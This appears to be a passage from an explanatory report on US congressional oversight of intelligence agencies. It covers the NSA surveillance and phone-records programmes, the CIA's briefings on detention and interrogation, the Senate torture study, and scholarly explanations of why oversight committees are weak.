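In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, the lawyers who had taken over Yoo's work, noticed that Yoo's analysis had left out an important provision of FISA. The provision allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. They also found that Yoo had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

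In March 2004 James Comey was acting attorney general because John Ashcroft was in hospital. He refused to approve parts of the programme when Bush's authorisation was about to expire. Comey told the inspectors general that one of his main worries was that Yoo's theory meant ignoring an act of Congress without fully telling Congress.

On the afternoon of 10 March, Cheney, Gonzales, Hayden and others met the whole Gang of Eight in the White House Situation Room. Bush had asked Cheney to tell the leaders about the dispute. Nobody invited the Justice Department, so any account the leaders heard of its objections came from officials who disagreed with the department.

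Gonzales's notes record that individual leaders expressed "thoughts and concerns". He told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2007, and later the inspectors general, that the consensus was nevertheless to continue. According to the leaked NSA draft, Hayden decided to carry on partly because the members had been supportive. After Gonzales testified, Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader in 2004, denied that there had been a consensus. Pelosi said she had made her disagreement clear. The inspectors general did not interview the leaders, because they considered this outside the scope of their review.

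Each side had a reason to remember the meeting its own way. Gonzales needed support that evening, when he went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the president's chief of staff to ask for a signature. By 2007 the programme was public and controversial, and the three Democrats had reason to distance themselves from it. A leader who asked worried questions without demanding a halt may also have sounded like a supporter to Gonzales.

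Ashcroft refused to overrule Comey. Bush renewed the programme the next morning on Gonzales's certification alone, and Comey and Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, prepared to resign. On 19 March Bush withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, though the FISA court approved a new version of that collection in July. Opposition inside the executive branch had changed the programme in nine days. By Hayden's account, no member of Congress had asked him to stop during more than two years of briefings.

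### The telephone companies

The NSA needed help from private companies because they owned the cables and switches that carried most of the traffic it wanted. It asked for that help, as it had in SHAMROCK decades earlier. Three agreed within days in October 2001. Together they could provide access to about 81 per cent of international calls into and out of the United States, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General. The NSA sent 147 letters to five companies over the next five years. It usually assured them in these letters that the president had authorised their help and that the attorney general considered it lawful.

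Companies took part in the programme voluntarily. One company's general counsel eventually decided against taking part, and another company stayed out for fear of legal liability. In June 2003, a company that was already helping asked for a written opinion from the attorney general and an order to comply. Ashcroft sent it a letter on 8 August. Rockefeller wrote to Cheney between the company's request and Ashcroft's letter, and got no answer. The government had to deal with the questions of the companies' lawyers because it could not run the programme without the companies, whereas it could proceed without Rockefeller's consent.

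It is unclear how much the leaders learned about the companies' role before December 2005. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA had secretly collected the call records of tens of millions of Americans. Members who attended the first full-committee briefings a few days later would not say whether officials had discussed the collection. "One of the problems is you never know what you don't know," said Senator Evan Bayh, who had just had his first briefing.

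Those briefings took place because Bush had nominated Hayden to run the CIA. Roberts insisted that his committee could not hold an informed confirmation hearing without them, according to his press release, *Senator Roberts Convinces White House*.

Lawsuits against the companies gave Congress more leverage. Customers had sued for huge sums, and in April 2007 the administration asked Congress to protect the companies from the lawsuits, without naming them. Rockefeller, by then the committee's chairman, said that senators must first see the legal opinions. On 9 October, six years after the programme began, officials gave the committee access to the opinions and to Bush's authorisations. Nine days later the committee approved a bill by 13 votes to 2.

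The law that followed in July 2008 shielded the companies but not government officials. It also gave the FISA court a larger role and made it harder for a president to claim that FISA did not apply. Rockefeller defended the immunity by arguing that companies afraid of lawsuits might insist on checking every request in court, which could halt intelligence collection. But the immunity also blocked lawsuits in which judges might have ruled on whether the programme was legal.

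### The phone records and the 2011 letter

From 2006, the NSA collected phone records in bulk under orders from the FISA court. The government relied on Section 215 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act, which let it obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It argued that practically everyone's call records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find unknown contacts of known suspects. The court accepted this argument in secret, and a member of Congress who read only the text of the law would have struggled to guess that it was being used for bulk collection.

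This time officials told both committees about the bulk collection of records, and the Senate committee held a closed hearing on it in May 2009. On 23 February 2010 the committee's leaders invited every senator to read a classified Justice Department paper on how the government used Section 215. The Senate renewed the law by voice vote the next day, which left little time to read the paper or ask questions about it. The committee's leaders repeated the invitation in February 2011.

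On 2 February 2011 the Justice Department sent both intelligence committees a letter and an updated paper, and asked them to let all members of Congress read the paper. The House committee, chaired by Mike Rogers, never offered it to the rest of the House. On 26 May the House voted 250 to 153 to extend Section 215 for four years. Dozens of those voting had first won their seats in November 2010, so they had also missed the committee's invitation to read the earlier version.

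Representative Justin Amash, one of the new members, made the omission public in August 2013. The committee's staff replied that members could have attended classified briefings and asked questions. But members need to know roughly what a secret programme does before they can ask useful questions, and they could have learned that from the paper. In this case, the executive branch had given the House committee the information, and the committee failed to pass it on.

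The Senate passed the extension by 72 votes to 23. Ron Wyden and Mark Udall were the only members of the intelligence committee to vote against it. Wyden warned on the floor that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the law, but he could not say what the interpretation was.

### Clapper's answer

On 12 March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified publicly to the Senate committee. Wyden asked whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. Clapper falsely answered "No, sir," and then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before and afterwards gave him a chance to correct his answer, but he let it stand until June, when Snowden's leaks revealed the programme.

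Clapper first said he had given the least untruthful answer he could in public. Later that month he apologised to the committee and said he had been thinking of a different programme, which collected the content of foreigners' communications. The two explanations are hard to reconcile. His defenders argue that Wyden already knew the answer and was pressing him to reveal a secret. Clapper could still have declined to answer, or offered to reply in a closed session.

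Clapper misled the public and lawmakers outside the committee, but not the committee's members, who had learned about the phone records years before. None of them corrected him publicly. Wyden could not do so without disclosing classified information, and he and Udall had too few allies on the committee to win a vote for disclosure.

### Would telling more people have helped?

Briefing the full committees and their lawyers in 2001 would probably have exposed the weaknesses in Yoo's opinions sooner. At the Justice Department, a second and third lawyer found those weaknesses as soon as they read the opinions. But officials controlled what they said and whom they invited, so briefing more people would not have gotten Harman a truthful answer to her question or brought Comey into the Situation Room.

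A fully briefed committee may also judge a programme differently from Congress as a whole, as happened with the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. In November 2013, after the leaks, the Senate committee voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have kept bulk collection and written its privacy rules into law. It voted 8 to 7 against Rockefeller's proposal to let the NSA keep the records for three years instead of five. In May 2014 the House voted 303 to 121 for a bill to end the NSA's bulk collection. A similar bill stalled in the Senate that November, two votes short of the 60 it needed, and Congress ended the programme in June 2015.

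## What was Congress told about CIA detention and interrogation?

In September 2002, CIA officials began telling the leaders of the two intelligence committees about the agency's harsh interrogation of suspected terrorists. The other committee members got their first briefing in September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. The leaders later disagreed about what officials had told them, and they had no shared written record to check. The Senate committee spent more than five years reconstructing the programme from over six million pages of documents, and during that time the CIA searched the committee's computers.

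### Who heard what, and when

On 17 September 2001 Bush authorised a covert action in which the CIA could secretly capture and detain people who posed a serious threat to Americans. The authorisation did not mention interrogation. The CIA eventually held at least 119 people and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on 39 of them. Interrogators slammed detainees against walls, kept some awake for up to 180 hours and subjected others to waterboarding, which simulates drowning.

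Most of the account below comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The early briefing dates come from the CIA's *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009), a list the agency compiled years after those briefings.

| Date | In the programme | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
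| 7 November 2001 | The CIA is exploring where it could hold prisoners | A CIA official assures the Senate committee that it will hear about each person the agency detains |
| August 2002 | The Justice Department approves ten techniques, and the CIA waterboards its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah | No known briefing on the techniques |
| September 2002 | A secret prison code-named COBALT opens | Officials brief Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi of the House committee on 4 September, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby of the Senate committee on 27 September |
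| November 2002 | A detainee chained to a concrete floor at COBALT dies, probably of hypothermia | Graham asks for the committee to make its own assessment |
| January 2003 | The CIA's director, George Tenet, issues the first formal guidelines, by which time the agency has detained 40 people | Graham leaves the committee |
| February 2003 | The CIA has videotapes of two detainees' interrogations | Officials brief Pat Roberts on 4 February, Jane Harman on 5 February and Jay Rockefeller later |
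| 2005 | The CIA outsources almost the whole programme and destroys the videotapes | Officials hold some briefings for Republicans only |
| 6 September 2006 | Bush acknowledges the programme, by which time 117 of the 119 have entered custody | The full committees get their first briefing |

James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, gave the November 2001 assurance. He disavowed torture but said the limits on interrogation were uncertain, according to a passage reprinted on emptywheel, a national security blog. The agency did not keep his promise. Until September 2006, it declined to answer questions about interrogation from senators other than the committee's two leaders.

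The first briefings came early enough for objections to matter, since about two-thirds of the 119 detainees entered custody after January 2003. Graham, the Senate committee's chairman, asked for more information, but CIA officials knew he would leave the committee in January and put him off until then. The agency's liaison to Congress wrote in an internal email of wanting to "get off the hook on the cheap", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014).

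Roberts, the next chairman, heard about Graham's proposed assessment at his briefing on 4 February. The CIA discouraged the idea and Roberts dropped it, according to emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2010), which quotes the CIA's memo of the meeting. Graham later said that a majority of the committee had supported the assessment. But the details were confined to the committee's leaders, so the CIA needed to persuade only Roberts.

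### The dispute over September 2002

In April 2009 the Obama administration published the Justice Department's memos on interrogation. Republicans argued that leading Democrats had known about the techniques for years without objecting. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee, asked for a list of who had attended briefings, and in May the CIA supplied one with 40 entries.

According to the list's entry for 4 September 2002, officials told Goss and Pelosi about the techniques "that had been employed" on Abu Zubaydah. The CIA had waterboarded him the month before. But the list does not name the techniques that officials described, as the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods* points out. Pelosi said officials had told her that the techniques were legal and that the CIA might use them in future, but not that it had already done so. Goss, who ran the CIA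 from 2004 to 2006, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the leaders had understood what the agency was doing.

The two senators who attended the second briefing also disagreed. Shelby's office said officials had told him about waterboarding, while Graham did not remember hearing of it, according to The Hill's *Shelby says he was told of waterboarding; Graham's account differs*. Both disputes were between a Republican and a Democrat, and by 2009 each party had a reason to prefer its own version. Democrats were condemning techniques that their leaders might have heard about without objecting, and Republicans wanted Democrats to share the responsibility.

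The CIA's inspector general wrote in a 2004 review, quoted in emptywheel's *More on CIA's Fictions about Congressional Briefings* (2009), that officials briefed the committees' leaders on the techniques in the autumn of 2002. That account deserves some weight because it predates the political fight. But it does not record what officials said about waterboarding, or whether they said its use had begun.

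Graham could check at least part of the CIA's account against the spiral notebooks in which he had logged his days for years. When he asked the CIA when it had briefed him, it gave him two dates in April 2002 and two in September. Graham said in an interview transcribed by Crooks and Liars (2009) that his notebooks showed no briefing on three of those dates, leaving only 27 September, and that the CIA agreed its records were wrong. The two April dates were especially implausible because the Justice Department did not approve the techniques until August.

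In May 2009, NBC News' *More errors in CIA interrogation briefing list* reported three more errors. According to emptywheel's *The CIA's Comedy of Briefing List Errors*, the CIA also described the 2002 briefings using the term "enhanced interrogation techniques", which it did not adopt until 2004. If so, someone wrote those entries well after the meetings. Leon Panetta, by then the CIA's director, told Hoekstra that the committee would have to judge for itself whether the list was accurate.

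Graham's memory may not have been perfect either. *Graham Corroborates Pelosi* (emptywheel, 2009) quotes him as saying he did not recall any staff at such a briefing, but the CIA's list includes two aides with the senators for 27 September.

The notebooks could show where Graham had been but not what officials had told him. A one-page statement listing the techniques and how often the CIA had used each would have answered the question that Pelosi and Goss were still disputing almost seven years later. It would also have prevented officials from overstating what they had disclosed and members from understating what they had heard.

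### Harman's letter and the videotapes

Jane Harman left better evidence than her colleagues because she put her concerns in writing within days. She had been the House committee's senior Democrat for only a few weeks when officials briefed her on 5 February 2003. They told her that the CIA had videotaped Abu Zubaydah and would destroy the tape after the inspector general finished an inquiry.

On 10 February Harman urged the CIA's general counsel, Scott Muller, to reconsider destroying the tape. Even if the law did not require the agency to keep it, she wrote, it would be "the best proof that the written record is accurate". She warned that destroying it "would reflect badly on the agency", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawmaker Urged CIA Not To Destroy Tapes*. CIA officials discussed with the White House how to answer her, according to emptywheel's *CIA Met with White House about How to Respond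 to Jane Harman's torture warnings*. Muller's reply, which Jane Harman's office (2008) later published with her letter, did not mention the tapes.

The CIA destroyed the tapes in November 2005. In *Additional Views*, a set of senators' statements published with the Senate study, Rockefeller wrote that this went against explicit direction from the White House and the director of national intelligence. Senator Angus King concluded from the study that CIA leaders had feared Congress might find evidence of misconduct on the tapes.

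Harman could not discuss her letter publicly because it was classified. In December 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, acknowledged that the tapes had been destroyed. Harman then said that, to her knowledge, nobody had told the House committee about the destruction, according to *Rep. Harman Calls on Her Letter to CIA to Be Declassified*, from Nancy Pelosi's office. Her letter had not saved the tapes, but it proved what officials had told her and that she had objected. Neither Pelosi nor Graham had similar proof from the 2002 briefings.

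### Did the CIA mislead Congress?

The Senate committee's Democratic majority found that the CIA had "actively avoided or impeded" congressional oversight. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected that finding, and *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014) sets out their objections at length. The CIA also rejected the finding in a formal response in June 2013.

The Republicans have a reasonable case on the timing of the first briefings. The majority criticised the CIA for telling the committee's leaders only after it had used the techniques. Chambliss and colleagues replied that a briefing in the month after a new activity begins is hardly an attempt to avoid oversight, and that the study did not establish when the CIA had first offered one. Congress is also usually away in August. But the law ordinarily requires advance notice of a significant new undertaking, and waterboarding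 surely qualified.

Their defence of the four-year restriction is weaker. They cited the statute that lets a president limit notice of a covert action, and argued that briefing only the committee's chairman and vice chairman was customary. But that statute allows notice to be limited to the Gang of Eight, not the Gang of Four. The CIA was also not solely responsible for the restriction. In a January 2006 letter, the office of the director of national intelligence said the White House had directed that only the committee's leaders and staff directors could see certain information.

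The same letter led to a dispute over documents. Rockefeller had sought more than 100 documents connected with the inspector general's 2004 review, and he wrote that the CIA refused to cooperate. The Republicans replied that the letter denied access only to the full committee and left the documents available to its leaders, including Rockefeller. That distinction is important, but the committee's other members still could not read the documents.

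The majority's strongest evidence concerns the accuracy of what the CIA told Congress. The majority identified about three dozen inaccurate statements in Hayden's April 2007 testimony to the committee. He said, for instance, that he knew of no CIA staff who had expressed concerns, although agency records described some "choking up" after watching waterboarding. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the CIA accepted that the testimony "contained some inaccuracies" and that it should have prepared Hayden better, but denied that he or the agency meant to mislead. Stephen Preston, then the CIA's general counsel, told Senator Mark Udall in 2013 that the agency's efforts to inform the committees "fell well short" of current standards.

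Whether the CIA intended to mislead Congress is harder to establish. The CIA argued that deceiving everyone for years would have required a conspiracy that included three former directors and many junior officers. The agency also gave the White House wrong information. In July 2003 its general counsel told senior officials there that interrogators had waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 11 September attacks, 119 times. The true figure was 183. Poor records and wishful thinking could explain some of these errors. King accepted that some CIA leaders had impeded Congress, but he also assumed that many officials believed their own claims about how well the techniques worked.

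The email about Graham is the clearest sign of deliberate avoidance, but it shows officials delaying an answer rather than giving a false one. The evidence that Congress received inaccurate information is very strong, stronger than the evidence of an organised plan to deceive it.

Officials also used the briefings to claim support they did not have. Rockefeller said he had been part of a "box checking exercise" that let the administration say it had informed Congress, and that he sometimes could not consult his own counsel or staff. After several senators had written to him with criticisms, Hayden told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that "this is America's program".

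The full committees acted against the programme fairly quickly once they knew about it. About a year after the first full briefing, House and Senate negotiators voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Both chambers passed the bill in February 2008, and Bush vetoed it on 8 March. Obama imposed a similar limit by executive order in January 2009.

### How the Senate committee made its study

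The Senate study grew out of the destruction of the interrogation tapes, which left written cables as the main surviving record of the interrogations. Rockefeller sent two aides to read the cables.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | The Senate committee begins investigating the destruction of the tapes |
| March 2009 | It votes 14 to 1 to study the whole programme |
| August 2009 | The Justice Department expands a criminal investigation, and the committee's Republicans soon stop taking an active part |
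| December 2012 | The committee approves the study by 9 votes to 6 |
| June 2013 | The CIA sends its response |
| April 2014 | The committee votes 11 to 3 to send the summary to the president for declassification |
| 9 December 2014 | The committee publishes the summary |

A small group of staff, led by Daniel Jones, did most of the research between early 2009 and late 2012. The CIA insisted that they work in a building it leased rather than in the committee's offices. They read cables, emails, internal memos, contracts and interview transcripts. The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages and has 38,000 footnotes, according to a floor speech by the committee's chairman, Feinstein (2014). The committee published a summary of about 500 pages, but the full study stayed classified.

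The conditions slowed the work. Senator Martin Heinrich wrote that the CIA took years to load millions of unsorted documents into a database, and that the executive branch withheld thousands of pages. The agency also could not produce every email the committee wanted, because it had not kept them all. The emails were valuable because officers wrote things in them that they left out of formal reports, and a member listening to a briefing could not have found such gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report* notes that some details of Abu Zubaydah's waterboarding appeared in emails but not in CIA cables.

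The committee interviewed no CIA officials for the study. The criminal investigation put potential witnesses in legal jeopardy, so the CIA would not make them appear. Staff relied instead on interviews already recorded by the inspector general and the CIA's oral history programme. Chambliss and his Republican colleagues objected that this left important questions open, including when Bush first learned of the techniques. CIA records show no officer briefing him on them before April 2006, but Bush wrote in his memoir that he approved them in 2002. The Republicans added that the committee had initially requested the emails of only 64 people, and never requested Tenet's.

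Critics had a point about the lack of interviews, since the Justice Department closed its investigation in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study. Waiting for witnesses would have delayed the study further, but their answers might have settled some arguments about intent. The Republicans' withdrawal also made the study easier to dismiss as partisan. King thought it accurate but regretted that the two parties had not produced it together. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, criticised its methods but still concluded from its findings that the CIA had tortured some detainees.

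The study shows how much a committee can learn when experienced staff can compare what officials said with what they wrote to each other at the time. It was also expensive and slow. The CIA said it spent more than $40 million on the project. The committee published the summary 12 years after Graham's briefing and almost six years after Obama's executive order, too late to affect any interrogation. In the two years between the committee's approval of the study and publication, the committee dealt with the CIA's objections and the executive branch reviewed the text.

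### The search of the committee's computers

The worst clash concerned the Panetta review, an internal account of the programme that CIA staff had begun writing under Panetta. Committee staff found drafts of it among the files the CIA had given them, apparently by mistake. Udall wrote that the drafts supported some of the study's main findings, including some the CIA disputed in its June 2013 response. The staff feared that the agency was again giving the committee inaccurate information. According to Ackerman (2016), in *'A constitutional crisis': the CIA turns on the Senate*, they took a printed part of the review to the Senate, where Jones locked it in a committee safe.

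CIA officials suspected that the committee's staff had the review. In January 2014, without telling the committee, they searched computers that the agency had agreed to leave alone. The CIA's acting general counsel then reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. When the press first reported the search in early March, CIA director John Brennan called the allegations "spurious". Feinstein described the search on the Senate floor on 11 March.

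In July the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, found that five agency employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly accessed the committee's files. He also found that the crime report about the Senate staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side. Brennan also set up a review board, which later recommended no discipline for the five employees.

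The CIA had a legitimate complaint, because the arrangement required the agency to review documents before committee staff took them out of the building. The Republicans blamed alleged misconduct by both sides. But the agency could have asked the committee how it had obtained the review, and Udall wrote that it never did. The search was possible because the committee had agreed to read the agency's files in a CIA building, on a computer network that the CIA ran, which also gave the agency access to the investigators' files.

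### The programme Panetta disclosed in 2009

On 23 June 2009, about four months after becoming CIA director, Panetta learned from subordinates about a secret counterterrorism programme dating from 2001. He ended it the same day and told both intelligence committees on 24 June. Congress had gone almost eight years without hearing of it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney linked to secrecy of CIA program*, sources familiar with Panetta's account said that Vice President Dick Cheney had directed the CIA to keep it from Congress.

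Officials did not say publicly what the programme was. Democracy Now!'s *CIA Had Secret Assassination Plan* (2009) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the CIA had wanted to capture or kill terrorists under a 2001 finding, and had spent money on planning and perhaps some training. Intelligence and congressional officials told the *New York Times* that the programme never became operational, according to Reuters' *Cheney told CIA to withhold information* (2009). Officials also told the Associated Press that earlier CIA directors had thought it too undeveloped to justify a briefing, in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review as *Officials say Cheney told CIA not to discuss program*.

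The law covers significant activities that an agency expects to carry out, as well as those already under way. The committees could not usefully hear about every idea that an agency considers and drops, but a plan to kill people abroad would be significant long before anyone acted on it. If the *Journal*'s account is right, the committees could not tell from the 2001 finding alone what the CIA was preparing to do under it. They learned of the programme only because a new director heard about it and disagreed with his predecessors.

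On 8 July, the day the White House threatened a veto over the Gang of Eight provision, seven House Democrats released a letter describing Panetta's admission that the CIA had misled Congress since at least 2001, according to Democracy Now!'s *Panetta Admits CIA Has "Misled" Congress* (2009).

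## Why is oversight often weak even when the committees are informed?

Members of the intelligence committees win few votes by studying the spy agencies, and secrecy shuts out the people who alert other committees to problems. The committees also share control of the agencies' budget, have small staffs, and rely on the agencies for most of what they know. Members tend to press less hard when the president belongs to their party. It is hard to judge how often the committees succeed because many of their successes and failures stay secret.

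### Police patrols and fire alarms

In the 1960s and 1970s, scholars often complained that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that Congress can oversee an agency in two ways and mostly uses the less visible one.

In a "police patrol", a committee inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, hoping to find violations and discourage others. This takes a lot of work, because members and staff have to read documents, commission studies, visit sites and hold hearings. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine an agency's decisions and to complain to the agency, the courts or Congress itself. Members can then wait for a complaint.

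Fire-alarm oversight works well when people know that an agency has harmed them. A farmer who is wrongly refused a subsidy finds out at once and can tell a representative, a lobby group or a newspaper, but a person whose calls the NSA intercepts usually never finds out. In *At a Crossroads, Part II*, Ross (2018), a former adviser to the Senate's Democratic leader, points out that watchdog groups, lobbyists, think tanks and journalists do much of the searching for problems on behalf of other committees. Ross calls the intelligence committees "the last line of defense" because almost no other outsiders can examine the agencies' work. Agency employees can complain to an inspector general, but the complaint may reach only a few members of Congress, as happened in February 2026.

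Because alarms are so rare, the committees have to rely on routine inspection. In *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), Loch Johnson, a political scientist who had worked for the Church Committee, counted about three years of intense investigation after alarms since 1975, compared with 28 years of routine inspection. The quality of the inspection depended heavily on the chairman. Johnson rated five of the nine Senate chairmen and four of the eight House chairmen as strong overseers, and found that an uncritical chairman usually led an uncritical committee. Even strong chairmen could miss a great deal. Lee Hamilton, whom Johnson rated highly, believed White House aides who falsely denied running a secret operation to help the Contras.

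### Bursts of scrutiny after scandals

Johnson later concluded that the committees respond reliably to scandals but rarely keep up routine monitoring. He set out this "shock theory" in a book that Slick (2018) reviews in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*. In this theory, Congress responds to a scandal or serious intelligence failure with a short, well-publicised investigation and may pass new laws. The committees then monitor the agencies intensively for a while, until members turn to other priorities and the next scandal catches them unprepared.

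The theory fits much of the history. Newspaper stories led to the Church inquiry, and the destruction of the CIA's videotapes led to the Senate's interrogation study. Johnson found that the committees investigate hardest when media coverage is sustained, so scrutiny of a secret programme may depend on whether somebody leaks it.

Edward Snowden's disclosures fit the theory less well. Johnson acknowledges that they filled front pages for months but produced only a modest response in Congress, although Congress did end the bulk collection of phone records two years later. The theory does not specify how large a shock has to be, so it explains past inquiries better than it predicts new ones.

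### What members gain from the work

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, puts much of the blame on Congress itself. Her study, *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), draws on interviews with more than 80 officials, legislators and staff. She also counted the hearings held by 15 committees in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005, and found that the intelligence committees held the fewest in every year but one.

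| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005, including closed ones for intelligence | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77, Oversight and Government Reform 91, Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered a year in the Senate, 1985 to 2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118, Banking 161, Commerce 241 |
| Senate committee members who served ten years or more, 1975 to 2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%, Banking 31% |
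| House committee members who served ten years or more | 5% | Banking 23%, Armed Services 32% |

The counts of hearings and bills are fairly weak evidence. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch more often and in more ways than scholars had thought, and that most research measures only one of those ways, usually hearings. Johnson cites earlier research which found that the most common method was contact between committee staff and agency officials. Zegart accepts that nobody can count these contacts. The number of bills is even weaker evidence, because the intelligence committees do most of their legislating through one authorisation act a year. Ross adds that the important parts of that act are in a classified annex.

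Zegart's evidence on incentives is stronger. In election-day polls over the previous two decades, voters in presidential elections never ranked foreign policy as the most important issue, and in 1996 and 2000 they ranked it last. Only 4 per cent of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy. Intelligence attracts even less interest, and no state depends on it as Iowa depends on farming. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, told Zegart that no member "ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee. In 1987, 73 per cent of the Senate intelligence committee's members also held a powerful post elsewhere in the chamber, such as a party leadership position or a seat on Appropriations, but by 2007 only 33 per cent did.

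Voters sometimes care about foreign policy. Nearly three in four told pollsters in November 2026 that the war with Iran was a major factor in their vote, according to Curlee. But Zegart distinguishes between a pressing issue such as Iran's nuclear programme and how an agency runs its personnel system. Voters can defeat a party over a war without rewarding the members who read the CIA's budget closely. Electoral incentives also change little from one Congress to the next, so they can't explain why the committees are much more active in some years than in others.

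### Term limits and inexperience

Few members arrive knowing much about intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that began in 2009 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while typically at least a third of the armed services committees' members have served in the military. Senator Bob Graham said learning the basics took half of a senator's eight years on the intelligence committee. Zegart argues that term limits then force members out just as they become useful.

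Her figures on long service overstate the effect a little. Until 2004, senators could normally serve only eight years on the committee, so few could have reached her ten-year mark. Most House committee members served four years or less, well short of their own limit. Ending term limits would keep only those experienced members who already want to stay.

Term limits are supposed to stop members from growing too close to the agencies, as the chairmen who oversaw the CIA before 1976 had done. Zegart doubts this explanation because Congress sets no such limits for the armed services committees. But the danger is probably greater in intelligence, where fewer outsiders can challenge a member who has become too trusting. Knowledge of the agencies does not guarantee scepticism. One critic called Porter Goss, a former CIA officer, an "unrelenting cheerleader" for the agencies, though Johnson thinks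 that description is too simple.

### Who controls the money

Agency officials who dislike an intelligence committee's decision can quietly appeal to the appropriations committees, which provide the agencies' money. Hamilton said that when he chaired the House Intelligence Committee, the agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" it in this way.

Secrecy also makes it hard for members to object in public. A senator who opposes a fighter aircraft in the defence budget can say so on the Senate floor and propose an amendment, but can say very little about a secret satellite. In 2004 Jay Rockefeller complained publicly about an unnamed programme that the Senate Intelligence Committee had twice voted to cancel, with support from both parties, but that the appropriators had kept going. The *New York Times* reported that the cost of the programme's satellites had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion,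 and that they could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather.

The appropriators have little time to study such programmes themselves. For the 2010 budget, the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee had seven professional staff to cover $636 billion of spending, or about $91 billion each. Intelligence was less than a tenth of that total. Senator Kit Bond said the subcommittee usually went through the whole intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

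When the Senate voted in 2004 on giving the intelligence committee power over appropriations, every member of the Appropriations Committee except Mike DeWine opposed it. DeWine also sat on the intelligence committee, so he would have kept his influence.

Sharing the work among committees also has advantages. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) describes the argument that more committees mean more members who know about secret activities. Simon (2008) cites a count of fifteen committees, besides the two intelligence committees, that oversee at least one agency with intelligence work. But Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that with many overseers, each does less and the agencies can choose the most sympathetic one. The satellite dispute supports Gibson's argument. A second committee can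 usefully check the first only if it has time to examine the programme.

### Small staffs that need the agencies' help

The Senate intelligence committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59 per cent. Ross reported in 2018 that the intelligence committees had about as many staff as in 1987, although the government had created five more intelligence agencies since then. Some staff may see certain NSA programmes while others may see certain CIA programmes, so often fewer than ten people are available to examine an issue.

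Other committees can call on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But for more than 40 years, the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department kept the GAO from auditing the CIA and many other intelligence agencies. A 2010 law made such audits possible but let the director of national intelligence decide the GAO's role, even though the audits would examine the director's own office and agencies.

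The committees have to ask the agencies for most of their information, and Ross says they must often negotiate for it. No clear rules determine which members and staff may see what. Members do not always use the access they have. One intelligence committee aide estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material.

Zegart thinks oversight would probably improve little even if the executive branch briefed Congress immediately and fully on every programme, because the value of a briefing depends on the questions members ask. The phone records programme supports this view, since both committees knew about it for years and few members objected. But the interrogation programme is evidence against it and shows that better information can make a large difference, because the full committees acted against the programme fairly soon after they learned of it.

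### The 9/11 Commission's verdict

The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in *Unity of Effort in the Congress*, a section of its 2004 report. It wanted a small group of members to have the time and power to master the subject. The Senate adopted some of the commission's recommendations in October 2004.

| Recommendation | What the Senate did |
|---|---|
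| Create a joint committee of both chambers, or give one committee in each chamber power to authorise and appropriate | Kept separate committees and separate powers |
| End term limits | Ended them |
| Limit the majority to one extra seat | Kept the one-seat margin it already had |
| Create a subcommittee for oversight, free from budget work | Created one |
| Reduce each committee to perhaps seven or nine members | Went from 17 members to 15, and later back to 17 |
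| Hire nonpartisan staff who serve the whole committee | Gave each member a designated aide and split staff funding between the parties |

The Senate also agreed to create an appropriations subcommittee for intelligence, but by 2011 it had never met. The House did less, and as of 2011 it still limited most intelligence committee members to four terms. In 2007 it set up a panel of appropriators and some intelligence committee members, but the panel could only give advice, and the House dropped it after four years.

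A senior Senate aide quoted in Roll Call's *Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas* (2005) thought ending term limits was the only meaningful change. The aide said real improvement required control of appropriations, because a single appropriations staffer could overturn the intelligence committee's decisions.

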